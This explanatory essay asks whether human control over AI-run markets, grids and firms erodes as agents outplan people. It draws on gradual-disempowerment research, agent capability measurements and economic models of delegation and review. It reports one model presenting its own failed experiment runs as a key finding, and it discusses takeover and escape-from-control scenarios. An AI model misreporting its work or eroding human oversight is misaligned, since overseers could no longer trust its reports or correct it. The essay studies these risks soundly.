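# Does Human Control over AI-Run Economic and Physical Systems Erode as Agents Outplan People?

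## What control means here, and the argument that it erodes

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over society's main systems as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without a sudden seizure of power. The idea covers politics and culture as well as economic and physical systems, such as markets, companies, power grids, vehicles and computer networks. AI agents run parts of these economic and physical systems. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as placing orders or changing settings, with little step-by-step instruction. The worry is that people will keep handing work to agents that plan better than they do, and will eventually find that they no longer control the outcome.

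A regional power grid might use a dispatch program that decides every few minutes which power stations should run and how hard, and sends out the instructions. The rules let the operator on shift overrule it. One hot afternoon, the program leaves idle a large gas plant that the operator would have started. There may be a good reason, such as a forecast of wind or a bank of cheap batteries two hundred kilometres away, or a sensor may be faulty. Someone who had spent years planning such afternoons by hand would have an opinion, but this operator has seen the program turn out right several thousand times and can't work through its plan before the next one replaces it. The operator also knows that a mistaken override could black out a city, and so leaves the plant off.

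This operator still has the same formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but has lost effective control, the practical ability to understand what a system is doing, change it, and make the change last without unacceptable losses. People can lose one of these abilities while keeping others. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two examples. In one, government officials find that they do not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. In the other, a corporate board is able to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, but the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy.

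In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that if a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because no signals come back about the position of the limbs. Similarly, an operator may have a working override button but lack the information needed to use it in time.

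*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires that people can, through suitable institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works. They don't have to follow every step a machine takes, just as most people can control a car without following everything it does. By this standard, a grid company may still have control when its operator is helpless, provided that it employs engineers who can test the program against past afternoons and rewrite it.

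### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can lose control while remaining well off in absolute terms. In this case, called relative disempowerment, they direct a shrinking share of resources and decisions. For example, if people direct 90 of 100 units of wealth today and 180 of 1,000 a generation later, the wealth they direct doubles but their share falls from 90% to 18%. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or influence the systems that supply them.

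*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reproduces a passage in which the roboticist Hans Moravec suggests how a falling share could lead to hunger. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people can pay. Moravec adds that governments could tax robot industry and use the money to support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". A falling share would therefore lead to hunger only if people's remaining political power failed to protect their ability to buy what they need.

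In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) draws a similar distinction between incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation, which people could suffer while living in great comfort. Bales adds a third notion, domination, in which one party holds illegitimate power over another, and notes that on some accounts the mere ability to exercise such power is enough. On those accounts, a population that lives well on the output of systems it could never overrule might count as dominated even if the systems always treat it kindly.

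### Takeover, misuse and power concentration

Gradual loss of control differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. Most of the argument about takeover is over whether AI systems would have goals that lead them to try. The argument for gradual erosion doesn't depend on such goals. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which agents are not deceptive and always follow human directions, but competition gives each firm and government a reason to hand over a little more control.

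Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, links the two dangers through the unreliability of today's agents. The agents can do a great deal, but their unreliability guards against a sudden takeover for now. Skorburg expects people to make up for it mostly by rebuilding human work around what the agents can handle, much as the driverless-taxi firm Waymo began in marked-off suburbs of Phoenix with new roads and dependable sunshine. Skorburg worries about this rebuilding more than about a rebellion. It would plausibly affect control, because a firm that has arranged its premises, schedules and jobs around an agent has to rearrange all of them to remove it.

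Misuse is different again, because a person supplies the harmful aim and the AI system may work exactly as its user intends. In power concentration, a few people gain control while most lose it. Under Bales's definition, humanity is not disenfranchised if one dictator with obedient machines decides where civilisation goes, because a human being still decides. Few people would find that consoling, but the distinction affects the remedy. Spreading control over the machines among more people would help against a dictator, but it does little good if nobody can control the machines.

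In practice these categories overlap. The first companies and politicians to adopt capable AI benefit from it, as 80,000 Hours points out, and their success pushes rivals to copy them. Concentration may therefore be an early stage of the gradual process, or the point where it stops.

### How the idea developed

Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might take over the control of mankind. Wiener complained that people dismissed this because they assumed a machine can never put out more than its makers put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that people might eventually understand such a machine, but only long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would come too late to matter. He illustrated this with a bottle factory set to maximise production,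 whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that the machines should have stopped six months earlier. This example has one owner and one machine, and the trouble comes from speed and a badly chosen goal rather than from competition.

The idea of drift entered the argument through a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it troubling before he learned who had written it. The passage describes humanity drifting into dependence on machines, without handing over its power or having it seized. People let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make. By then, switching the machines off would amount to suicide.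 The passage also describes an alternative in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and the rest of humanity becomes superfluous. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy's essay doesn't develop the argument about dependence far, because his own fears were mostly about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology that can copy themselves.

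Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the degree to which an AI system does what the people or institution it serves want), turned the idea into a claim about how AI systems learn. His March 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes a failure in two parts, rather than the stock image of a malicious system that surprises its makers. In the slow part, machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure. For instance, a company's reported profit is easier to measure than whether the company does anyone any good. In the fast part, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these come to dominate a system until it suddenly breaks down.

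In a long argument in the comments, Carl Shulman, who also writes on the long-run effects of AI, complained that readers came away thinking there would be no robot armies. Christiano agreed that armies belonged in the second part. He also granted that the first part was misleading in one respect, because an onlooker might find the slow period quite short, with a takeover perhaps a year or so later. He had dwelt on the slow period because it holds the last moments at which people could still have done something. A sentence from the same exchange describes the grid operator's position at its worst: "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored". So even for Christiano, one of its main authors, the gradual story was never a complete alternative to takeover, since it describes the stage at which people lose control and leaves open what happens afterwards.

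Two years later, Andrew Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) described how humanity could die out because of AI without any single human or machine agency causing it. A robust agent-agnostic process runs in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Critch's definition, as quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*, gives wars and economies as the obvious examples. One of the post's stories concerns a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and come to need nothing from anyone outside. Replacing any one of these companies with a better-behaved one would not remove the pressure to produce, because that pressure comes from the others. An early objection, still disputed, was that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would surely not use its resources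 against them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) combined these ideas in a paper they circulated in January 2025 and published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026, the term "gradual disempowerment" had reached the general public through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

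### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which in the plain restatement by 80,000 Hours come to roughly this:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, by and large serve human interests.
2. Several things keep them doing so: votes, consumer demand, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. A system that comes to rely on AI in place of people will serve people less well.
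4. AI systems may win the key roles partly because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly than people would, which makes matters worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, as when rich companies sway governments.
6. The process could end in a permanent loss of human influence and, at the extreme, in extinction.

The paper's most useful distinction, made in its second claim, is between explicit influence, which people exert when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicit influence, which they have because they are needed. A shipping company cannot do what all its crews refuse to do, so it has to keep them fed, paid and willing to work, whatever its directors think of them. Nobody designed this protection or wrote it into law. If agents plan the routes, buy the fuel and steer the ships, customers can still take their business elsewhere, but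 the crews can no longer influence the company by refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues expect explicit influence to weaken too. This could happen if most of the money in a market came from companies buying from other companies, which would make consumers' choices matter less.

This position paper reports no experiments, and its claims are not equally strong. Wars and pollution are apparent counterexamples to the first. 80,000 Hours defends it by pointing to growth in population, wealth and lifespan, which is fair, but those gains all came while economies needed human workers. No advanced economy has ever run without them, so nobody has seen whether votes and purchases alone could keep one serving people. The argument rests mostly on the third claim, which depends on the answer. Such explicit influence might be enough, especially if people had capable agents of their own to exercise it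 with, and Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose control to agents that follow their instructions.

### The economic and physical part as a chain

Applied to markets, companies and machinery, the argument has six steps. First, agents become better than people at planning tasks that matter, such as buying fuel or routing freight. Second, firms that delegate, which means letting an agent decide or act for them, outperform firms that don't, so the others start delegating too. Third, human review, in which a person checks an agent's decisions and can stop or reverse them, declines because the decisions are too fast and too numerous. Fourth, people who no longer make the decisions lose the skill to judge them. Fifth, grids, vehicles and computer networks come to depend on the agents that run them, until separating the two is expensive. Sixth, agents direct a growing share of income and investment.

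Each link in the argument can fail independently. An agent that plans very well inside a warehouse may plan badly during a strike or a flood. A monopoly grid company faces no pressure from rivals. A regulator may require human review and pay for enough reviewers, and a company can drill its staff in the manual procedure every few months. Operators at one utility may forget how to dispatch a grid while those at a neighbouring utility remember. Owners may keep firm control of the profits without knowing how their agents earn them.

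Strong evidence for one link, such as the planning ability of current agents, should therefore not be taken as evidence for the whole chain. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate empirical or theoretical argument for every arrow in a pathway of this sort. If all six links have to hold, the probability of the chain is the product of each link's probability given the links before it. With a hypothetical probability of 90% for each link, the whole chain has a probability of about 53%. With 80% for each, it has a probability of about 26%.

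Multiplying the six probabilities can mislead, however, because the links share causes. Fierce competition speeds up delegation and also tempts firms to cut reviewers and training, so someone who accepts the second link should probably raise their odds on the next two. Anyone who estimates each link separately without this adjustment will get too low a total. Some bad outcomes also don't require all six links. Resources could flow to agents' projects even when human supervisors are skilled and attentive, because the supervisors cannot match the agents' returns. Breaking one link therefore prevents only the outcomes that depend on it.

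### Low influence and lost influence

A loss of human influence would be a catastrophe on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind if it lasted. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term direction, together with the permanent loss of every realistic means of restoring it. The loss of influence could happen quietly. In their sketch, which resembles the grid operator's case at the scale of a civilisation, people transfer one decision after another for sensible reasons, the institutions through which they might object grow weak, and people keep their formal authority after losing the influence that once went with it.

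They use two quantities to keep the ideas apart. *H*(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, stands for the influence people have at time *t*. *Q* stands for the probability that people keep their influence or get it back, given that some AI-driven process *F* is under way:

*Q* = P(not *E* | *F*), where *E* is the permanent loss of meaningful influence.

*H* describes how things are and *Q* is a forecast. There is no agreed way to measure either, but we can still distinguish them. Suppose operators at two grid companies defer to the dispatch program equally often. One company keeps a staffed manual control desk and runs the grid from it for a weekend every year. The other has sold its desk and lost the last employee who knew how to use it. If we apply *H* and *Q* to a single grid, *H* is the same for both companies today, but *Q* is much lower for the second.

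A system in the second company's condition is close to lock-in, a state in which going back to human operation costs so much that no one with the authority to order it will do so. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how this might happen to a whole economy. In his scenario, people have delegated the world's work to something like a hundred billion AI employees. A government that wanted to undo this would have no other workforce to turn to, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose it.

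Shulman doubted that the world could stay half-controlled for long. If people still have AI systems that serve them fairly well, Shulman argued, they will immediately use them to build better ones and reverse much of the damage, but if they have lost the power to reverse it, they will lose nearly everything. On this view, *H* either recovers or collapses, depending on whether people can still reverse the damage when they try. Others object that gradual scenarios leave out how hard people would fight to regain control.

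Permanence is also the hardest part of the claim to support. Decades of low influence would not prove it, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who asserts it to explain why influence could not be restored. For the second grid company, that means showing why it could not hire, train and rebuild over ten years at a price its customers or its government would be willing to pay.

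## Where AI agents plan better than people, and where they do not

The argument starts from the claim that agents plan better than people, but "better" can refer to several abilities. The dispatch program on the regional grid is faster than its operator and considers more options. If 40 power stations can each be on or off, there are 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion, and software can rule out most of them without checking each one. The program can still pick a poor plan, because it ranks plans only by the costs and forecasts that its engineers supplied. Planning well over long periods is another separate ability, since a program could choose well every afternoon in July and still empty a reservoir that the region needs in August.

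Programs of this kind are optimisers, which search possible plans for the one that scores best on a set measure. Grid companies used them long before anyone talked about AI agents, so in this narrow sense software has outplanned people for decades. Agents extend this to work where nobody has listed the options in advance, so they have to figure out which steps a job needs, gather the information and recover when a step fails. Most careful measurements of this ability come from software and AI research, so they are only indirect evidence of how well agents would plan for ports and power stations.

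### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can handle. The method, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating its success to task length. The curve has roughly this form:

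*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

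The 27 hours measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a long task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The horizon is therefore mainly evidence of how steadily an agent can work through a series of connected steps.

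In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. A more serious worry is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

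*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a separate statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't affect recent growth in the same way, because current agents passed the 30-minute mark some time ago.

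Reliability is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to put an agent in charge of something. If, for illustration, *b* is 1 and *h* is 27 hours, the same agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Even 99% is too low for some purposes. A dispatch program that issues a plan every five minutes issues 288 a day, and if 1% of them were bad, operators would get about three bad plans a day. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate to the others. At that rate, the 99% horizon in this example would take between six and seven doublings, or about two years, to reach 27 hours.

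An average can also hide jobs that an agent does dependably. METR's example is an agent built on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of tasks close to that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks the agent did dependably could hand over only those, well before the agent was reliable overall.

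### Work without an answer key

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. AI companies find such tasks the easiest to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can mark millions of attempts, as in coding and much of mathematics, but badly when the answer takes a year to arrive or experts disagree about what counts as a good one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

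METR has started testing such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, in one task models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and the staff considered none of them useful. But according to the same account, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These judgments are hard to reconcile, but probably mean that the best designs are now nearly good enough. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

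Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models against the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The top scorers in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

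A month later Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

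The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had carried out most of the plan competently, but this conclusion was worthless. In November, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. Agents can consider more options than any person, but in open-ended work they often don't, and they may choose poorly when they do.

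Epoch's results come from a single research organisation whose work involves a lot of judgement, and a freight office or an accounts department may have more routine tasks to hand over. Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% does not mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have collected their points on the easier requirements. They would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for revision if a colleague had submitted it.

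METR's 27-hour estimate and the string of agent failures that Epoch reports can both be accurate. The 27 hours is a 50% horizon, meaning that an agent fails about half the tasks of that length, while Epoch counts work as a success only if a manager would accept it as it stands. The people in METR's trials know little about the project beforehand, like new hires, whereas Epoch's employees know their organisation, its readers and its past mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

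### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies use their own agents heavily, and their records provide evidence of how agents plan outside tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

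龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the September report, gives more figures. By mid-August, the research department's agents were running for 3.1 standard working days for every day its people worked, and a growing number of researchers kept four or more sessions going at once. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. These figures illustrate the agents' advantage in speed and breadth, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

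The agents' output consisted mostly of code, technical help, and launching and monitoring experiments. High-level planning, such as deciding what to do or whether to continue, made up a small part of it. OpenAI measured activity by the volume of text, so a one-word decision to stop an experiment counts for far less than the experiment's code, which may run to thousands of words. The company may also have kept such decisions for its staff whether or not an agent could make them. The small share therefore doesn't prove that agents can't plan at that level.

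The subtitle of OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), "The jagged frontier", refers to the unevenness of agents' abilities. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching for faults as a model learns, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). Code is usually easier to check than a research plan, so agents evidently don't always succeed at tasks whose answers are easy to check.

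A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly that length, far below METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, the horizons people extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of this difference may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. An experienced employee can often do in an hour what takes a newcomer a day, so a two-hour task at OpenAI could be harder than a two-hour task at METR.

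Even if the whole gap is real, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months at METR's pace, which is a short delay for anyone worried about human control over the coming decades. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, benchmark trends will be a poor guide to when agents can run anything complicated, but four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will.

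### Whether a person improves an agent's plan

An agent could plan better than a person and still plan worse than the two together. This happened in chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov and others tried games in which each side paired a person with a program. For some years, a good pair could beat the strongest programs playing alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner had less and less to add.

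A little arithmetic explains why the advantage can disappear even if the person gets no worse. Let *a* be the share of the agent's plans that are good, *c* the share of bad plans that a reviewer catches and fixes, and *s* the share of good plans that the reviewer spoils by mistake. Review then improves the results only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*, which is the same as saying that

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *s*).

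In a made-up example, a reviewer fixes 60% of an agent's bad plans and spoils 6% of its good ones. This raises the number of good plans from 65 in 100 to about 82, but lowers it to about 92 if the agent already gets 95 right. Review stops helping once the agent is right about 91% of the time.

In the formula, all mistakes are equally serious and the reviewer is equally likely to catch any of them. Real mistakes vary in both respects, and a reviewer who sometimes spoils a good plan may still be worth having if the bad plans they stop would have been disastrous. People can also concentrate on the errors that agents tend to miss. In GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment, for example, a colleague who looked at the settings could have found the cause without being better at coding. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent choosing between its own plan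 and a person's can't replace an outside judge.

People still have plenty to contribute on Epoch's tasks, although the scores measure only the agents' own output, so they don't show how much better a mixed team would do. But Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. The organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work, without having waited for an agent that could plan a whole research project. Firms in competitive markets have a further reason to cut back review once it costs more than it saves.

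### From research tasks to ports and power stations

None of these tests put an agent in charge of a port or a power station, so applying them to such systems takes some inference. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with rougher data. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent's coding horizon is therefore not enough to predict how well it would manage a warehouse.

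A better guide is how soon and how clearly anyone can tell a good plan from a bad one. The premise that agents outplan people already holds where engineers can state the goal and score a plan within seconds, such as when choosing which power stations to run within known limits or which lorry should make which deliveries. Optimisers search these problems faster and more widely than people can. Agents have also matched or passed skilled people at many coding tasks with checkable answers, including writing the kind of code these scheduling systems need. Even here, a plan can fail if its model of the world is wrong, as when a delivery route relies on a bridge that has closed.

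Agents come close to outplanning people on work that takes hours or days and has a clear brief, such as tracing why a line keeps tripping or comparing bids for a year's supply of fuel. Evidence from METR and OpenAI suggests that agents can finish a good share of comparable jobs in the fields tested, but not dependably enough for an owner to stop checking, so better reliability would matter more here than greater ability.

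For now, agents do not outplan people where the hard part is deciding what the plan should achieve or noticing that the whole exercise rests on a mistake. No program can check overnight whether a transmission line should be built, or which customers should lose power first in a shortage. An agent that mistakes its own faulty settings for a discovery could go wrong in much the same way as Wiener's bottle factory, and faster. People who continue to make these decisions keep a good deal of effective control, provided they can still tell what the agents below them are doing.

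## How competition rewards firms that let agents decide

Given how unevenly agents perform, a cautious company might let them draft plans and have its staff approve each one. The technology allows this, but the second step in the argument is that competition prevents it, because a company that insists on approving everything loses ground to companies that don't.

Suppose two freight brokers find lorries for other companies' goods. At one, an agent quotes a price and books the lorry within seconds. At the other, an agent does the same work, but an employee checks every booking, so the customer waits about twenty minutes. Some customers take the faster quote. The slower broker also employs more people per load, so it has to either earn less or charge more and lose more customers. As its profits shrink, lenders ask for higher interest and investors put their money into its rival. Eventually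 the owner has to copy the rival, sell the business or close it. In each case, agents end up deciding more of the market's bookings, even if the owner still believes people should approve them.

This story depends on customers who mind waiting twenty minutes. A power company that arranges to move a transformer six months ahead probably wouldn't notice a delay that short.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to reach investment and supply chains as agents come to make better and faster decisions there, and they think firms with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. They list three other incentives. Agents are easier to scale up than people, since a broker needs years to train another experienced dispatcher but can run another copy of an agent for the price of the computing. Employing people is also more heavily regulated. An employer has to follow minimum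 wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for a dispatcher, and software has few equivalent requirements. Finally, companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect agents to take over.

Falling investment in skill could do damage even if the expectation behind it is wrong. If brokers stop training dispatchers because they expect agents to replace them in five years, but the agents still need supervision then, fewer people will be able to provide it.

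Similar pressure can act on people inside a company. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models it with a payoff for each worker of

*u* = *y* − χ × max(0, *ȳ* − *y*)

where *y* is the worker's output, *ȳ* is the average output and χ sets the penalty for falling below average, such as lower pay or a worse ranking. If the average is 100 and χ is 2, a dispatcher who does without AI and produces 90 gets 90 − 20 = 70. When everyone uses AI equally, nobody is below average and nobody pays the penalty, but the threat of it still leads them to rely on AI more than would be best for them as a group.

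### When review pays for itself

A company that cared only about money would still pay for human review if it saved more than it cost. Counting how many plans a reviewer fixes and spoils leaves out the price of the mistakes and of the reviewer's time. With these included, review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* × *M*

On the left, *p* is the agent's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *L* is the loss from each error. On the right, *c* is the cost of reviewing one decision, *w* is the rate at which the reviewer wrongly overrides the agent and *M* is the cost of each wrong override.

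Suppose the broker's agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, each mistake costs $1,000, and a reviewer catches half of them. Review then saves an average of $10 a booking. Suppose it also costs $5 a booking in staff time, plus an average of $2 because the reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of bookings at a cost of $200 each. The total cost is $7, so the review is worth having. If the broker then buys a better agent that gets only 0.5% of bookings wrong, an equally skilled and careful reviewer saves only $2.50 a booking, while review still costs $7.

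If the lorry is carrying $100,000 of vaccines that a mistake would ruin, the same reviewer saves $250 a booking, even with the better agent. Review would be worth its cost until the agent made fewer than about one mistake in 7,000 bookings. The value of review therefore falls as agents improve and rises with the stakes. A firm that follows this reasoning would first stop checking decisions where mistakes cost little, and keep checking those where mistakes cost a lot. It might also give better agents bigger jobs. If the error rate falls to a quarter while the loss per error quadruples, review is worth as much as before.

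Competition mostly affects *c*, the cost of each review. A twenty-minute wait loses no orders if every broker takes twenty minutes. But suppose a rival starts answering in seconds and the wait now loses one order in 50. If an order earns $150, each review costs $3 more, which cancels the gain in the first example even though the agent is no more accurate.

Careful review can also become more expensive as the agent improves. When the agent's output is nearly always right, the pay needed to keep reviewers checking it carefully rises sharply. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, in work described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*.

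A rough calculation shows how expensive this could be. Suppose the broker can't see whether its reviewer is checking, so it pays a bonus for every booking that turns out well. With the first agent, careful checking raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point (half of 2%). If a proper check is $5 worth of trouble to the reviewer, the bonus has to be at least $500 a booking to make checking worthwhile. With the better agent, it has to be $2,000. No broker would pay this. Planting mistakes among the bookings to see whether the reviewer finds them would be cheaper, but it would still cost something.

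Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm could cut its review by about a quarter by choosing the second system. Competition might therefore reward agents that need less review as well as agents that nobody reviews, a possibility missing from the story of the two brokers.

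### How fast delegating firms could take over a market

A simple model gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that delegating firms begin with a share *S* of a market and their sales grow at a rate *g*, while everyone else's sales grow at a rate *h*. The delegating firms reach half the market after

*t* = ln((1 − *S*)/*S*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years.

Firms that let agents decide would need about 78 years to reach half the market if they started with 10% and grew 8% a year while their rivals grew 5%. After 20 years they would have only 16%. If they grew 30% a year instead, they would need about 10 years, but the whole market would have to triple in that time. That could happen in a young industry but is very unlikely in freight.

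The model assumes that growth rates never change and that no firm changes whether it delegates. If instead 5% of the remaining business moved over each year because its owners copied the delegating firms, those firms would reach half the market in about 10 years rather than 78. Copying accounts for nearly all of that reduction, because even with no growth advantage the delegating firms would reach half the market in 11 or 12 years. How fast delegation spreads may therefore depend less on how profitable it is than on how readily managers imitate one another, which they can do long before a rival's accounts show any benefit.

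Liability is one of several things that could remove the growth advantage, because *L* in the review condition is the firm's own loss. If the law makes the broker pay for all $100,000 of ruined vaccines, review is easily worth its cost. If the broker is liable for only 1%, its own loss is back to $1,000 and it has no financial reason to check, even though the total loss is still $100,000.

Insurance could discourage or encourage human review. A policy that covers an agent's mistakes regardless of how the firm supervises it gives the firm less reason to review its decisions, whereas an insurer that charges less to firms with good reviewers helps pay for them. Some customers may also pay extra to have a person decide. A hospital might want a dispatcher it can telephone, and if enough customers want the same, the careful broker can stay in business.

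Market power matters too, because a firm with no rivals can't lose customers to a faster one. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a related trap, in which firms replace workers with AI and the workers' lost spending reduces everyone's sales. In its illustrative figures, scaled to a wage of $100, AI does a task for $30, so the firm saves $70, less the cost of fitting the AI into its operations. The sector loses $35 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss.

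Automating is then each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. In a sector with very many firms, they automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. They can all foresee this, but each would lose by stopping, and a voluntary agreement fails because every firm gains by breaking it. More productive AI makes the problem worse. A monopolist avoids this problem because it bears the full $35.

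The model is about jobs, not human review of agents' decisions, and the monopolist in it holds back from cutting jobs because it worries about losing sales. That restraint wouldn't necessarily extend to human control, because a monopolist can also save money by dismissing its reviewers. A lack of rivals lets a company keep people in charge but doesn't give it a reason to. Monopoly also gives a few owners a great deal of influence, so relying on it to slow the loss of control to agents would mean accepting more concentrated power.

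### Slow decisions and economic growth

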